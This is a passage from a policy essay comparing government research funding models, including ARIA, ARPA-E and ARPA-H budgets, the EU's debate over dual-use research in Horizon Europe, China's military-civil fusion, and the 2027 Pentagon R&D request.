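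Counts of this kind are easy to misread, because ARIA's companies might have found investors without it. Steven Chu, US energy secretary when ARPA-E began work, told Grove that private money followed that agency's awards "within months", and the total came to $1.8 billion between 2009 and 2016. But when Goldstein and colleagues compared ARPA-E's start-ups with similar firms, they found no clear advantage in venture capital.

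There is better evidence that ARIA's managers stop projects. Its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, told Parliament that one programme director had decided within six months to close two projects. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), also shows that ARIA publishes its plans for each programme and asks for comments before funding begins, although the law would let it keep more secret. Outside experts review its controversial research on cooling the climate and can criticise it publicly, but they cannot stop it. Gur argued that giving committees a veto would make the agency too cautious.

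Governments adopted the ARPA model before anyone had tested it properly. In a 2019 study quoted by Grove, economists at MIT called DARPA "very resistant to systematic evaluation". The problem extends well beyond these agencies. Mohsin (2026) writes in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* that evaluators rarely, if ever, rigorously establish what would have happened without a particular public research grant.

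ARIA is young enough to measure the effect of its funding better. When a programme director considers several proposals equally good but can fund only some of them, the agency could choose by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers. The director would still decide which proposals entered the lottery. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence of the funding's effect than a long list of successful companies, although the results would take years.

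### How secure the budgets are

The American civilian agencies have had less secure budgets than DARPA. For fiscal 2027 the president requested 17 per cent more for DARPA than Congress had provided for 2026, but 37 per cent less for ARPA-H and 43 per cent less for ARPA-E. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed $300 million for ARPA-E, $100 million more than the request but $50 million less than the 2026 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

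Congress has often protected both agencies. In 2017 President Trump proposed abolishing ARPA-E, but Congress raised its budget slightly. ARPA-H has received $1.5 billion every year since 2023, even when the president requested $5 billion or $945 million. For fiscal 2026, however, Congress cut ARPA-E's budget by 24 per cent, from $460 million to $350 million, after the administration proposed a 57 per cent cut.

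The proposed cuts probably did not target the ARPA model. In the same 2026 proposal, energy research overall would have lost 67 per cent and health research 36 per cent, far more than defence, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. ARPA-H would have lost about as much as its field, and ARPA-E somewhat less. ARIA's experience supports this view. The British government promised it £1.2 billion over four years, rising to £400 million a year by 2030, while several of the country's research councils were pausing grants.

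When a small agency's budget is cut, its project funding falls by a larger percentage than its total budget if running costs stay the same. ARPA-E expects to keep the same staff in 2027 and spend $40 million on running costs. Under the president's request, those costs would take up 20 per cent of its budget, up from 11 per cent, and project funding would fall by almost half.

A stable total budget does not protect individual programmes either. In August 2025 the government ended ARPA-H projects worth around $150 million, including work on AI for medical imaging and on protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, according to BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head*. A health department spokesperson said that ARPA-H constantly checks whether its programmes match the administration's priorities. ArentFox Schiff's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing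 Fluctuations* reports that in early 2026 the agency laid off at least 15 people the same week it received its full $1.5 billion. The power to end failing projects quickly also lets an agency end promising ones for political reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened unless the agency publishes the projects' milestones and results.

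## The European Union's separation of civil and military research

The European Union has separated civil and military research more strictly than the United States, where the law allowed the civilian agency ARPA-H to run a competition jointly with DARPA. Projects under Horizon Europe, the Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, must focus exclusively on civil applications, and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. The Union made its first exceptions to the civil-only rule in December 2025. It is now negotiating a successor programme, due to start in 2028, that would be much more open to military uses.

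The European Commission proposes the rules and runs the research programmes. The Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, and the elected European Parliament must both approve the rules before they become law.

### How the two programmes work

The civil rule applies to a project's purpose, not to later uses of its results. Horizon Europe can fund a drone that inspects power lines, even if an army might later buy one. It cannot normally fund work to make the drone resistant to military jamming.

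| | Horizon Europe | European Defence Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget, 2021–27 | €95.5 billion | Just under €8 billion, about a third of it for research and the rest for development |
| Topics | Researchers propose their own in some parts; the Commission and member states set them in others | The Commission and member states set most of them, based on military needs |
| Choice of projects | Independent experts score scientific quality and, in most parts, expected impact and planning | Independent experts also score the benefit to Europe's defence industry and security |
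| Ethics review | Applicants report ethical issues, including possible misuse, and experts review serious cases | Similar review, plus a ban on funding weapons that international law prohibits and lethal autonomous weapons that could strike people without meaningful human control |
| Partners from outside the Union | Most can join, and those from associated countries such as Britain can usually receive money | Mainly Norway and, since December 2025, Ukraine |
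| Publication | Scientific articles must be free to read | Results may be classified |

The Defence Fund also addresses the lack of a customer, a problem for civilian agencies such as ARPA-E. Before it pays for a prototype, at least two governments must intend to buy the product or use the technology. This makes adoption more likely, but it favours large contractors with contacts in several defence ministries over start-ups.

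### The case for loosening the rule

Critics of the separation argue that it wastes money and time. A drone company would have to apply separately for funding for its civilian and military models, with different partners and timetables, while another team might be using defence money to solve the same problem. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, called the division between civil and defence applications "very often artificial", Science|Business reported in July 2025. Nikos Loutas, director of innovation at the NATO military alliance, has argued that military programmes once drove breakthroughs but that innovation now comes largely from civilian organisations, according to Science|Business. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made any delay in using civilian organisations' work look more dangerous.

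Armed forces can already read published research and buy civilian products, which weakens the argument about civilian innovation. The rule only stops the civilian research budget from paying to adapt them for military use. Loosening it would therefore help most where adaptation is expensive and the company is too small to pay for it or to join a Defence Fund project.

In January 2024, the Commission set out three options in a white paper for public consultation. It could keep the existing separation and improve the links between the two programmes. It could drop the civil-only rule in selected parts of Horizon Europe's successor. Or it could create a new fund for dual-use research, which would have kept the civil-only rule elsewhere but given applicants a third set of rules to learn.

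Science|Business reported that universities generally did not favour dual-use research. The body that represents German universities warned that money for civilian research might be diverted to dual-use and military work, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). Companies that sell to the military had more to gain from the second option, since it would let them apply for funding from a much larger budget.

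### The exceptions of December 2025

The first change came before the new programme, when *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opened one part of Horizon Europe, the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, to defence-related projects. The Accelerator gives grants and investment to small companies whose products are too risky for private investors. Parliament approved the law by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025).

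The law contains two exceptions to the civil rule. Ordinary Accelerator awards may now support products with potential military uses, "while advancing civilian application use". A separate scheme that invests in growing companies may also support critical defence technologies, and has to encourage dual-use potential only "where appropriate". The second exception goes much further, because it lets a civilian research programme invest in a product with no civilian use. The rule still covers the rest of Horizon Europe, including ordinary university grants.

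Parliament and the Council cited the war and a gap in funding to justify the exceptions. They argued that small defence companies have more trouble raising money than other companies, that the Defence Fund is not fast or flexible enough, and that neither it nor an existing defence investment scheme can invest directly in a company's shares. These are reasons to give small defence companies a source of investment, but they do not show that the money should come from the civilian programme. The same law could have given the Defence Fund the power to buy shares.

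The US Air Force's open competitions seem to have helped small firms win military contracts and private investment, which gives some reason to expect the first exception to work. But the Air Force could buy the products itself, whereas the EIC has no armed forces to equip. The new law requires the Commission to monitor how it uses the exceptions, but not to compare the winners with companies it turned down.

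The same law changed the Union's digital technology programme so that it can now support dual-use projects of every kind. The law also provides for "AI Gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI models, and describes them as key infrastructure for AI in defence. A computing centre can serve both civilian and military aims more easily than most research projects can, because a hospital and an army can use the same machines without agreeing on a design. They would still compete for computing time when the centre was full.

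### The proposals for 2028

The Commission's proposal of July 2025 went further than the white paper's second option. The Commission had earlier announced that only the EIC would support dual-use projects, but the proposal allows them throughout the next programme, which will also be called Horizon Europe. Zaharieva said the programme would be "open to dual use by default". The Commission proposed a programme budget of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034.

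Purely military research would mostly stay separate. The Commission wants to run it under a new European Competitiveness Fund, for which it proposed €234.3 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). That fund would combine 14 existing schemes, so defence research would be only part of it. Neth-ER, which represents Dutch research organisations in Brussels, supports this arrangement and wants all defence research kept in the fund.

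National research ministers accepted dual-use projects in September 2025, but only in a limited and reasoned way, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 26 June 2026. According to the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the position makes "dual-use by design" one of the programme's general principles and would let the EIC support defence-focused advanced technology, up to a maximum share of the innovation budget. It leaves out everything that depends on the Union's long-term budget.

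Christian Ehler, the member leading Parliament's work on the law, told Science|Business that he was "relatively sceptical" about merging civil and military research. The Commission had wanted the EIC to take a "DARPA-like" approach to defence and dual-use start-ups. Ehler's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) replaced that wording with a call for an "ARPA-like" approach, with independent programme managers but no special mission in defence. He also wanted Horizon Europe's topics to be chosen separately from the Competitiveness Fund, because he feared established companies would otherwise steer the research.

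Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The committee asked for €200 billion and a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities. The full Parliament still had to approve the position, and talks with the Council could not begin until national governments had agreed on their own, including the funding amount. Parliament was still debating the long-term budget in late November, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

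By early December 2026, Parliament and the Council had agreed on only one change to Horizon Europe's civil rule, the 2025 law. They had not agreed to open the programme starting in 2028 to dual use, although the Commission and the Council both wanted to.

### Secrecy and foreign partners

Opponents of the change worry that secrecy and export controls will spread to ordinary laboratories. Some of these laboratories are already subject to export controls, because European law restricts the export of listed dual-use technology regardless of who funded the research. Sending a file abroad can count as an export. The law exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. New funding rules would not change these controls, but more laboratories would face them if the money drew researchers towards listed technologies and practical development.

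Under the 2025 law, only companies from the Union, Ukraine and those members of the European Economic Area that take part in Horizon Europe, such as Norway, can receive the new defence investments. Britain and Switzerland take part in Horizon Europe but do not qualify. A European company controlled by investors from such a country can qualify only if it provides security guarantees that its own government has approved.

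The Commission may, but need not, limit which foreign companies can apply for ordinary Accelerator awards for projects with potential military uses. The European Parliament and Council stated that this power does not affect purely civilian projects. That protects openness as long as purely civilian projects are easy to distinguish from those with potential military uses.

Civil and military research would be harder to tell apart if every part of the programme allowed dual use. The European University Association objects to the Council's text for this reason. It argues that dual-use work should be limited to clearly identified calls for proposals with strong safeguards, which would give applicants more legal certainty. A Canadian laboratory could then see from the start which projects might exclude it. The proposal would keep much of the benefit of dual-use funding, though a company that discovered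 a military use halfway through a civilian project would have to apply again.

The Council of the European Union wants the published plans for each part of the programme to state any restriction on foreign partners, and it wants measures to be proportionate to the risk. These safeguards address some of the association's concerns, but they leave the Commission to judge the risk, and officials probably have more to fear from wrongly admitting a partner than from wrongly excluding one.

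Civilian status has not guaranteed openness either. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes in 2024, although its founding treaty rules out work for military requirements. DESY, a German research centre with a similar commitment to peaceful research, banned joint publications with institutions under sanctions. Altmann and colleagues cite both cases as damage to science, but the cases also show that governments and laboratories can cut off partners even in purely civilian research. Keeping the civil rule would therefore remove only one reason for exclusion.

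### Whether military aims would displace civilian ones

René Repasi, who leads Parliament's work on the detailed programme, has argued that dual use undermines the promised budget increase, Science|Business reported. Funding military adaptations would leave less money for other work if the total budget is fixed, though it may not be. Even if a third of the proposed €175 billion went to projects with military aims, civilian research could still receive more than the current programme's original budget, ignoring inflation.

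The better comparison is with the budget governments would approve if the programme stayed civilian. Some may be willing to pay more because of the threat from Russia, much as rivalry with the Soviet Union helped NASA get funding. In that case, dual use could bring civilian research extra money. If governments would have paid the same amount anyway, Repasi is right. Nobody can observe that alternative budget, but the Council's maximum for defence projects in the EIC at least limits one possible loss. The Council has not set a similar limit on dual-use work in the rest of the programme.

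### Civil clauses in Germany

Many German universities and research institutes have adopted civil clauses, which are commitments to do research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. Altmann and colleagues trace them to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. Its predecessor had contributed to Hitler's war effort, and the new university wanted to break with that past.

A clause of this kind clearly rules out a contract to design a missile. It is much less clear whether it rules out work on a better battery that an army might also use, and universities handle such cases differently. Many clauses state principles without a detailed procedure for enforcing them. Germany's constitution also protects the freedom of individual researchers, which makes it legally difficult for a university to forbid a professor's project.

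The clauses came under pressure after 2022. In its 2024 report, the expert commission that advises the German government on research proposed ending the separation between civil and military research. In March 2024 the research ministry called for closer cooperation between the two and financial incentives to encourage it. In June 2024 the directors of DESY asked whether its restriction to peaceful research was still appropriate, and opponents at the laboratory started a petition.

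The case for loosening the separation of civil and military research is perhaps stronger in Germany than in the United States. American universities have long done military research, so the Pentagon can turn to them when it needs a specialist. A German ministry cannot easily turn to a university with a civil clause, even if that university has the country's best laboratory in the field.

Altmann and colleagues, a group of physicists and other researchers called the Science4Peace Forum, want to keep the clauses. They argue that science serves humanity best when researchers from every country can take part and use the results, and that only civilian projects can guarantee this. They also fear that universities short of money will accept military work because the civilian alternative has disappeared, and so abandon their voluntary clauses without anyone having decided that the military research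 was more valuable.

Japan's national science council promised in 1950 never to take part in research for war. When the defence ministry began to fund university projects in 2015, the council objected to government intervention in the research and asked for more civilian funding, under which scientists could work independently and publish freely. This objection concerns the conditions attached to the money, so a defence ministry could meet part of it by letting researchers choose their methods and publish everything, as some American military grants do.

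It could not answer the moral objection that some scientists do not want to help build weapons at all. A civil clause protects them from pressure to do so, but it also binds colleagues who think helping to defend Europe is a duty. A university could protect both groups by letting individuals refuse military work, although refusing would be hard for a young researcher whose laboratory depended on such work.

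### Whether research topics shift under threat

The dispute assumes that a security threat can change what researchers study. Estonia, which borders Russia, is a test case from before the civil rule came into question. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, 2026) examines whether the projects in Estonia's national research database changed after war began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. It uses 17,952 records from 2000 to 2019, covering national, European, private and other funding.

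They first collected 5,449 abstracts of research on war, crises and technologies with possible military uses, and matched them with the same number of other abstracts from the same fields and years. They turned each text into a list of numbers that gives more weight to words that are frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. Each project's score is then

s = g · d, where d = (p − n) ÷ |p − n|

Here g stands for the project's words, p for the average war-related or dual-use text and n for the average comparison text. All the project lists are the same length, so a higher score means that the project's wording is closer to p than to n. Gao and Ding calculated separate scores for explicit language about war and for dual-use technology. They then tested whether the yearly figures jumped in 2014 or began to follow a different trend. A dagger marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

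| Measure | Jump in 2014 | Change in yearly trend after 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Average dual-use score | +0.0014 | +0.0003 † |
| Share of projects with a high dual-use score | +0.8 points | +0.6 points † |
| Average score for explicit war language | −0.0007 | −0.0003 |
| Average dual-use score, weighted by project budget | +0.0031 † | 0.0000 |

A high score is one that only 10 per cent of projects exceeded before 2014. The change in trend implies that by 2019 the share of projects with high scores was about 3 percentage points larger than the earlier trend would have predicted. Language about war itself did not become more common. Larger projects appear to have changed at once and smaller ones gradually. After 2014, crisis-related wording increased most in computer science, energy and engineering, and fell in materials and life sciences.

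These results are consistent with researchers responding to a threat by moving towards useful technologies without calling their work military, but they are weak evidence that the war caused the change. Although the data cover thousands of projects, the test of trends rests on 20 yearly figures, only six of them from 2014 or later. Gao and Ding also did not compare Estonia with a country further from Russia, such as Portugal. Computing was growing quickly everywhere in those years for commercial reasons, and a similar shift in Portugal would suggest that this growth explains Estonia's.

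The scores also measure how applicants described their projects, which may differ from the work they did. A researcher who thinks funders care about security can reword a proposal without changing much else. Gao and Ding acknowledge that they found an association rather than a causal effect, and that the database leaves out classified research, where the shift could have been larger.

Horizon 2020, which ran for most of the years after 2014, had the same civil-only rule as Horizon Europe. If the shift in Estonia was real, any European-funded projects that were part of it were subject to that rule. The rule restricts the stated purpose of research but leaves scientists free to choose subjects that interest the armed forces. Removing it may therefore change what scientists study less than either side expects, and have more effect on who pays for the military version and which foreigners can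 join.

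## China's military-civil fusion and the argument from rivalry

China had already made combining civilian and military work a national strategy while European governments were arguing over whether a civilian programme should pay for military work. Rivalry with China is probably the strongest reason given for keeping so much American research in security budgets. The argument is that a country that moved its money to civilian research alone would fall behind an opponent that kept funding military research.

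### What military-civil fusion is

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of getting military and civilian organisations to share technology, people and facilities. An earlier version dates from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts this with Xi Jinping's aim of integrating the two sectors to strengthen both the armed forces and the economy. Much of the current effort goes into spin-on, the military use of civilian technology.

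Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later the Communist Party set up a central commission, headed by Xi, to run it, and the provinces set up their own commissions. These details come from *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat reprinted by QOSHE.

The government has used several instruments:

- **Money.** By 2022 it had opened more than 30 industrial bases that offered tax breaks and subsidies to civilian firms willing to supply the military. Provincial governments also invested in companies such as Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016.
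- **Shared laboratories.** In 2016 a national marine science laboratory in Qingdao and the navy's submarine academy created a joint laboratory. Its researchers have fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for finding submarines.
- **Purchasing.** The armed forces put tenders online, published catalogues of the equipment they wanted and set pricing rules for civilian contractors. Tengden later sold them a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system.

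American officials have described the policy as compulsory. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in 2020 that Chinese companies had to share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Whatever the law requires, many firms have commercial reasons to take part. McFaul and colleagues note that military suppliers can get subsidies, a better reputation and access to later contracts that are not open to everyone.

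Chinese officials have since stopped using the term in most public documents. Xi last used it publicly in about 2019, and it does not appear in the five-year plans of 2021 and 2026. The 2026 plan has a chapter on "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities", in EUCLERA's translation. Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* treats the chapter as continuing fusion policy and notes its "green channels" for moving civilian technology into military use more quickly. *China Pursues ‘National Strategic Integration’ for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian institute IDSA, describes a broader programme that has succeeded fusion.

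The article that QOSHE reprinted argues that officials hid the policy because it had become a liability. In 2020 the United States restricted Chinese students and researchers with links to the strategy, and then restricted investment in companies that supported the Chinese military. There is good evidence that the policy continued. The party's charter still listed it after a revision in 2022, several provincial offices stayed open, and the Qingdao laboratory kept working under a blander name. The claim about motive is an inference, but it fits the timing of the US restrictions.

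### What the Chinese military buys

The best public evidence on how the policy works in AI comes from McFaul and colleagues, who collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted anything that supported AI or autonomous systems, including drones, simulators and data processing, but left out medical systems. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers classified the 338 that won two or more.

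| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Share of contracts | Disclosed value, $ million | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | 48% | 100.8 | 26% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 26% | 43.4 | 11% |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | 26% | 242.9 | 63% |

The shares and the number of state-enterprise contracts are calculated from the study's other figures. Private companies won the most contracts, but those won by state enterprises were much larger, averaging about $747,000 compared with $170,000. An electronics group won 90 contracts, the most of any state enterprise. Only one private company, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

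Nearly half of the contracts in the university row went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with long-standing military ties. Ordinary civilian universities won most of the rest. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of military links had rated low risk, won five contracts.

These figures probably understate the number of contracts going to private firms, because the study did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. Among organisations with two to nine contracts, three-quarters were private. But the study relied on what companies said about their ownership, and some of those it counted as private almost certainly have hidden ties to the state.

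The disclosed contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The data leave out classified purchases, where state enterprises may win a much larger share. The study also cannot show that fusion policy brought in the private firms. China's technology industry grew enormously over the same years, so a military buying AI would have found more private sellers even without a national strategy. Still, the study is good evidence that private firms now have a real part in this market.

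Private firms also lead in supplying the military with tools based on DeepSeek, a family of Chinese language models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

### The obstacles

Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, are more sceptical about the system as a whole. They credit the reforms with helping long-term research in AI, quantum science and aerospace, but ten state conglomerates still dominate the arms industry. The conglomerates' heads hold the rank of vice-minister, which gives them influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Contracts also often have vague specifications and flexible deadlines.

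Private firms face complicated licensing, strict secrecy rules and weak protection for their inventions. Corruption is also a problem, and since 2023 the leadership has removed senior generals responsible for buying equipment, along with executives of state arms companies. The government has had a draft law on military-civil fusion since 2018 but has never published it.

Some of the criticism comes from inside China. In late 2025 Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, called for tighter budgets and stronger supervision of purchasing. State media have complained that the civilians who now make up about 80 per cent of the military's factory inspectors need retraining.

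Liao and Arostegui both work at the US Army War College, and they rely partly on general comparisons that do not measure military results, such as the low profits of large Chinese state companies. Many of the problems they describe also exist in the United States, where the Pentagon has trouble buying from new firms and getting finished technology to its troops. Their account is somewhat reassuring for Americans who fear that fusion lets China move technology easily from the laboratory to the battlefield.

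### What China spends

China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), 7 per cent more than in 2025, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). The budget leaves out some military spending. Tian and Su's *A New Estimate of China’s Military Expenditure* (2021) puts the total for 2019 at 1.66 trillion yuan, 38 per cent above the official 1.2 trillion. Their institute, the Stockholm-based SIPRI (2026), estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025 and the United States $954 billion. The Lowy Institute cites estimates for recent years ranging from $235 billion to $700 billion, and lists research among the items China funds partly outside the defence budget.

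China's total research and development spending was over 3.92 trillion yuan ($569 billion) in 2025, or 2.8 per cent of GDP, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). This is not comparable with the $199 billion that the American government spent in 2024, because the Chinese figure includes research by private companies. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025), enterprises of all kinds carried out 78 per cent of the work and universities 8 per cent. About 81 per cent of the money went on development and 7 per cent on basic research.

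The communiqué does not divide research into military and civilian, and its notes on coverage do not mention military research at all. There is therefore no Chinese figure to compare with the 53 per cent of American federal research money that went to defence in 2024, and any claim that China spends more or less than the United States on defence research is a guess.

### The argument and its weak points

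The argument from rivalry runs roughly as follows:

1. Military strength depends on research.
2. Falling behind a rival is costly, because it could lead to defeat or to giving way under threat.
3. The rival will continue its military research whatever we do.
4. So a country that shifts its research money to civilian work alone will be less safe.

Military strength depends on civilian research as well as research paid for by a defence ministry. China's own policy is evidence of this, since much of it is an attempt to use what civilian firms and universities already know. The robot maker Unitree says that it has always been a civilian company and that third parties made the military versions of its machines. An article in War on the Rocks accepts this, and argues that the Chinese system brought the military to Unitree without an order or a secret contract. If a strong civilian robotics industry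 is a military asset for China, a strong American one would be an asset for the United States too. Fusion therefore supports investing in civilian technology, and making it easier for the armed forces to buy, more than it supports keeping research in the defence budget.

That reply is much weaker for technologies with few civilian customers. No company will develop a hypersonic missile or a quieter submarine for the consumer market. China has made slow progress on engines for its J-20 stealth fighter despite having the world's largest manufacturing industry, which suggests that civilian industrial strength does not automatically carry over to military technology.

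The harm from a lag depends on its size and on the technology involved. A country with enough forces to deter an attack may lose little by having the second-best radar. But defenders of military research can answer that weapons take a long time to develop. GPS took 22 years from the start of the programme to full operation. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may start the research a decade too late. Uncertainty about Chinese spending also gives cautious officials a reason to assume the worst. Long development times are a good reason to keep specialist teams together in peacetime, though they do not show how many teams a country needs.

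The assumption that a rival's plans are fixed also needs checking, because the rival may be responding to us. If both sides add research and each cancels the other's advantage, both end up no safer, with less money for everything else. Each side does cite the other. China Daily reported the 2026 Chinese budget alongside the larger American one and said much of the American money was aimed at China. SIPRI links Japan's build-up to concerns about China and North Korea, and Taiwan's 14 per cent increase in 2025 to rising tension and Chinese military drills.

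The evidence that China's budget follows America's is weaker. Between 2016 and 2025 American military spending rose by 11 per cent after inflation and Chinese spending by 62 per cent, but China's spending was 1.7 per cent of its GDP in both years. In 2025 American spending fell by 7.5 per cent, mainly because Congress provided no new military aid for Ukraine through the Pentagon, while Chinese spending rose by 7.4 per cent. China's budget seems to have grown with its economy. If so, American restraint alone would probably not lead China to limit its spending, which supports the argument from rivalry, but an American cut would probably not cause a Chinese surge either. These figures cover whole military budgets, however, and research spending may not follow the same pattern.

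Critics of a shift to civilian research can also argue that rivals can read the results civilian scientists publish. Knowledge that reaches both sides equally makes both richer but gives neither a military advantage. The country that did the work usually keeps some lead, because it has the trained people and the first companies. Published research also helps allies, and studies of defence research have found large benefits across borders. Restricting research also has drawbacks. After a 2024 congressional report on Chinese military links, the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, ended partnerships with two leading Chinese universities. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could damage useful research and American scientific leadership.

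### A two-country example

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to keep a sum of money in defence research or shift it to civilian research. The invented numbers below show each country's gain or loss, in billions of dollars a year, compared with both keeping the money in defence.

Shifting research from military to civilian aims brings a country $3 billion in civilian benefits. If only one country shifts, it loses $6 billion worth of security and its rival gains $5 billion worth. If both shift, the military balance stays the same.

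| | B keeps | B shifts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +5, B: −3 |
| **A shifts** | A: −3, B: +5 | A: +3, B: +3 |

If B keeps its defence research, A gets 0 by keeping its own and −3 by shifting. If B shifts, A gets 5 by keeping and 3 by shifting. A therefore does better by keeping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both keep the money in defence and gain nothing extra, although each would have gained $3 billion if both had shifted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

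The result depends on three quantities: the civilian gain from shifting (c), the loss from falling behind (l) and the gain from getting ahead (a). Both countries prefer a joint shift to the present position whenever c is positive. But neither will shift first if l exceeds c, and neither will keep to a joint shift if a exceeds c.

| Situation | c | l | a | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side fears a lag and wants a lead | 3 | 6 | 5 | Both keep |
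| Each side fears a lag but gains little from a lead | 3 | 6 | 2 | Each shifts only if it expects the other to |
| Civilian research replaces most of the lost military strength | 3 | 2 | 2 | Both shift, whatever the other does |

Much of AI may be close to the last row of the table, since armed forces can adapt what civilian firms build. Missiles and submarines are probably closer to the first. A government could therefore shift some fields to civilian aims without waiting for its rival, and keep others in defence. People who argue from rivalry overlook this option when they treat defence research as a single block.

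In the middle row, the obstacle is a lack of trust, which better information could be enough to overcome. Two governments that wanted only to avoid falling behind could each start with a small shift, publish the figures and continue if the other did the same.

Even in the first row, an agreement could last if the countries expected to deal with each other for many years. A country that secretly kept its defence research would get $5 billion a year instead of $3 billion until its rival found out and caught up. After that, both would get nothing. If each country discounts future gains by 7 per cent a year, it gains by cheating only if discovery and catching up together take 14 years or more. Judging by GPS, a major military system can easily take longer than that.

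An agreement would also need a way to check what each side was doing. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have trouble deciding whether a laboratory that studies underwater gliders is civilian. China publishes no breakdown of its military research and has removed the term "military-civil fusion" from most public documents, while the United States keeps some of its own programmes secret. Until each government can see more of what the other is funding, neither has much reason to hold back first in the fields where falling behind would be most dangerous.

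## The American and British research budgets of 2026

Rivalry with China may justify keeping some fields in defence research, but it does not determine how much to spend on them. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $343.7 billion for the Pentagon's research, development, test and evaluation account in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. This was 63 per cent more than in 2026. The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. By early December Congress had not agreed on final funding for either.

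### What the Pentagon asked for

The best source is *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's second name for the Defense Department), which lists every research programme in the request. The next table is calculated from its totals. "One-time" money is what budget officials call mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide in a law separate from the annual spending bills. For 2026 it came from the budget law of July 2025.

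| Budget activity, $ billion | 2025 actual | 2026, annual bill | 2026, with one-time money | 2027 request | One-time part of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Applied research | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Advanced technology development | 9.8 | 12.1 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Advanced components and prototypes | 35.7 | 31.9 | 42.4 | 103.8 | 60.3 |
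| System development | 23.9 | 29.9 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 1.2 |
| Management support | 12.7 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Operational system development | 51.4 | 49.9 | 69.0 | 132.8 | 45.6 |
| Software pilot programmes | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Golden Dome fund | under 0.1 | 0 | 21.1 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| Total | 143.3 | 144.9 | 210.4 | 343.7 | 124.9 |

Golden Dome is a planned missile-defence system for the United States. Its fund is part of the research account, although $3.3 billion of the fund's 2027 request is for buying and running equipment.

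Prototypes and upgrades to existing systems account for 94 per cent of the $133 billion increase over 2026. Basic research would shrink to 0.6 per cent of the account, from 1.9 per cent in 2025. Classified programmes would grow from $37.2 billion to $58.7 billion. Spillovers from the Pentagon's past university grants are a poor guide to what this money would yield.

In the Army's part of the exhibit, funding for basic research would fall by a quarter from the amount in the annual bill, and funding for applied research by 40 per cent. Separate budget lines for basic, applied and advanced AI research, worth $68 million together in 2026, would disappear, though some of the work may continue under other headings. Funding for humanitarian mine clearance technology would fall from $36.3 million to $7.6 million, while funding for applied research on "lethality technology" would rise by almost a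 third.

The request would cut the Pentagon's main medical research programme, which is outside the RDTE account, from $2.5 billion to $1.0 billion. Civilian hospitals can use better treatments for bleeding and burns almost immediately, so this is probably some of the most useful defence research for civilians. The request would therefore reduce several kinds of defence research with the clearest civilian value while more than doubling the prototype budget.

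### How large the cut to basic research is

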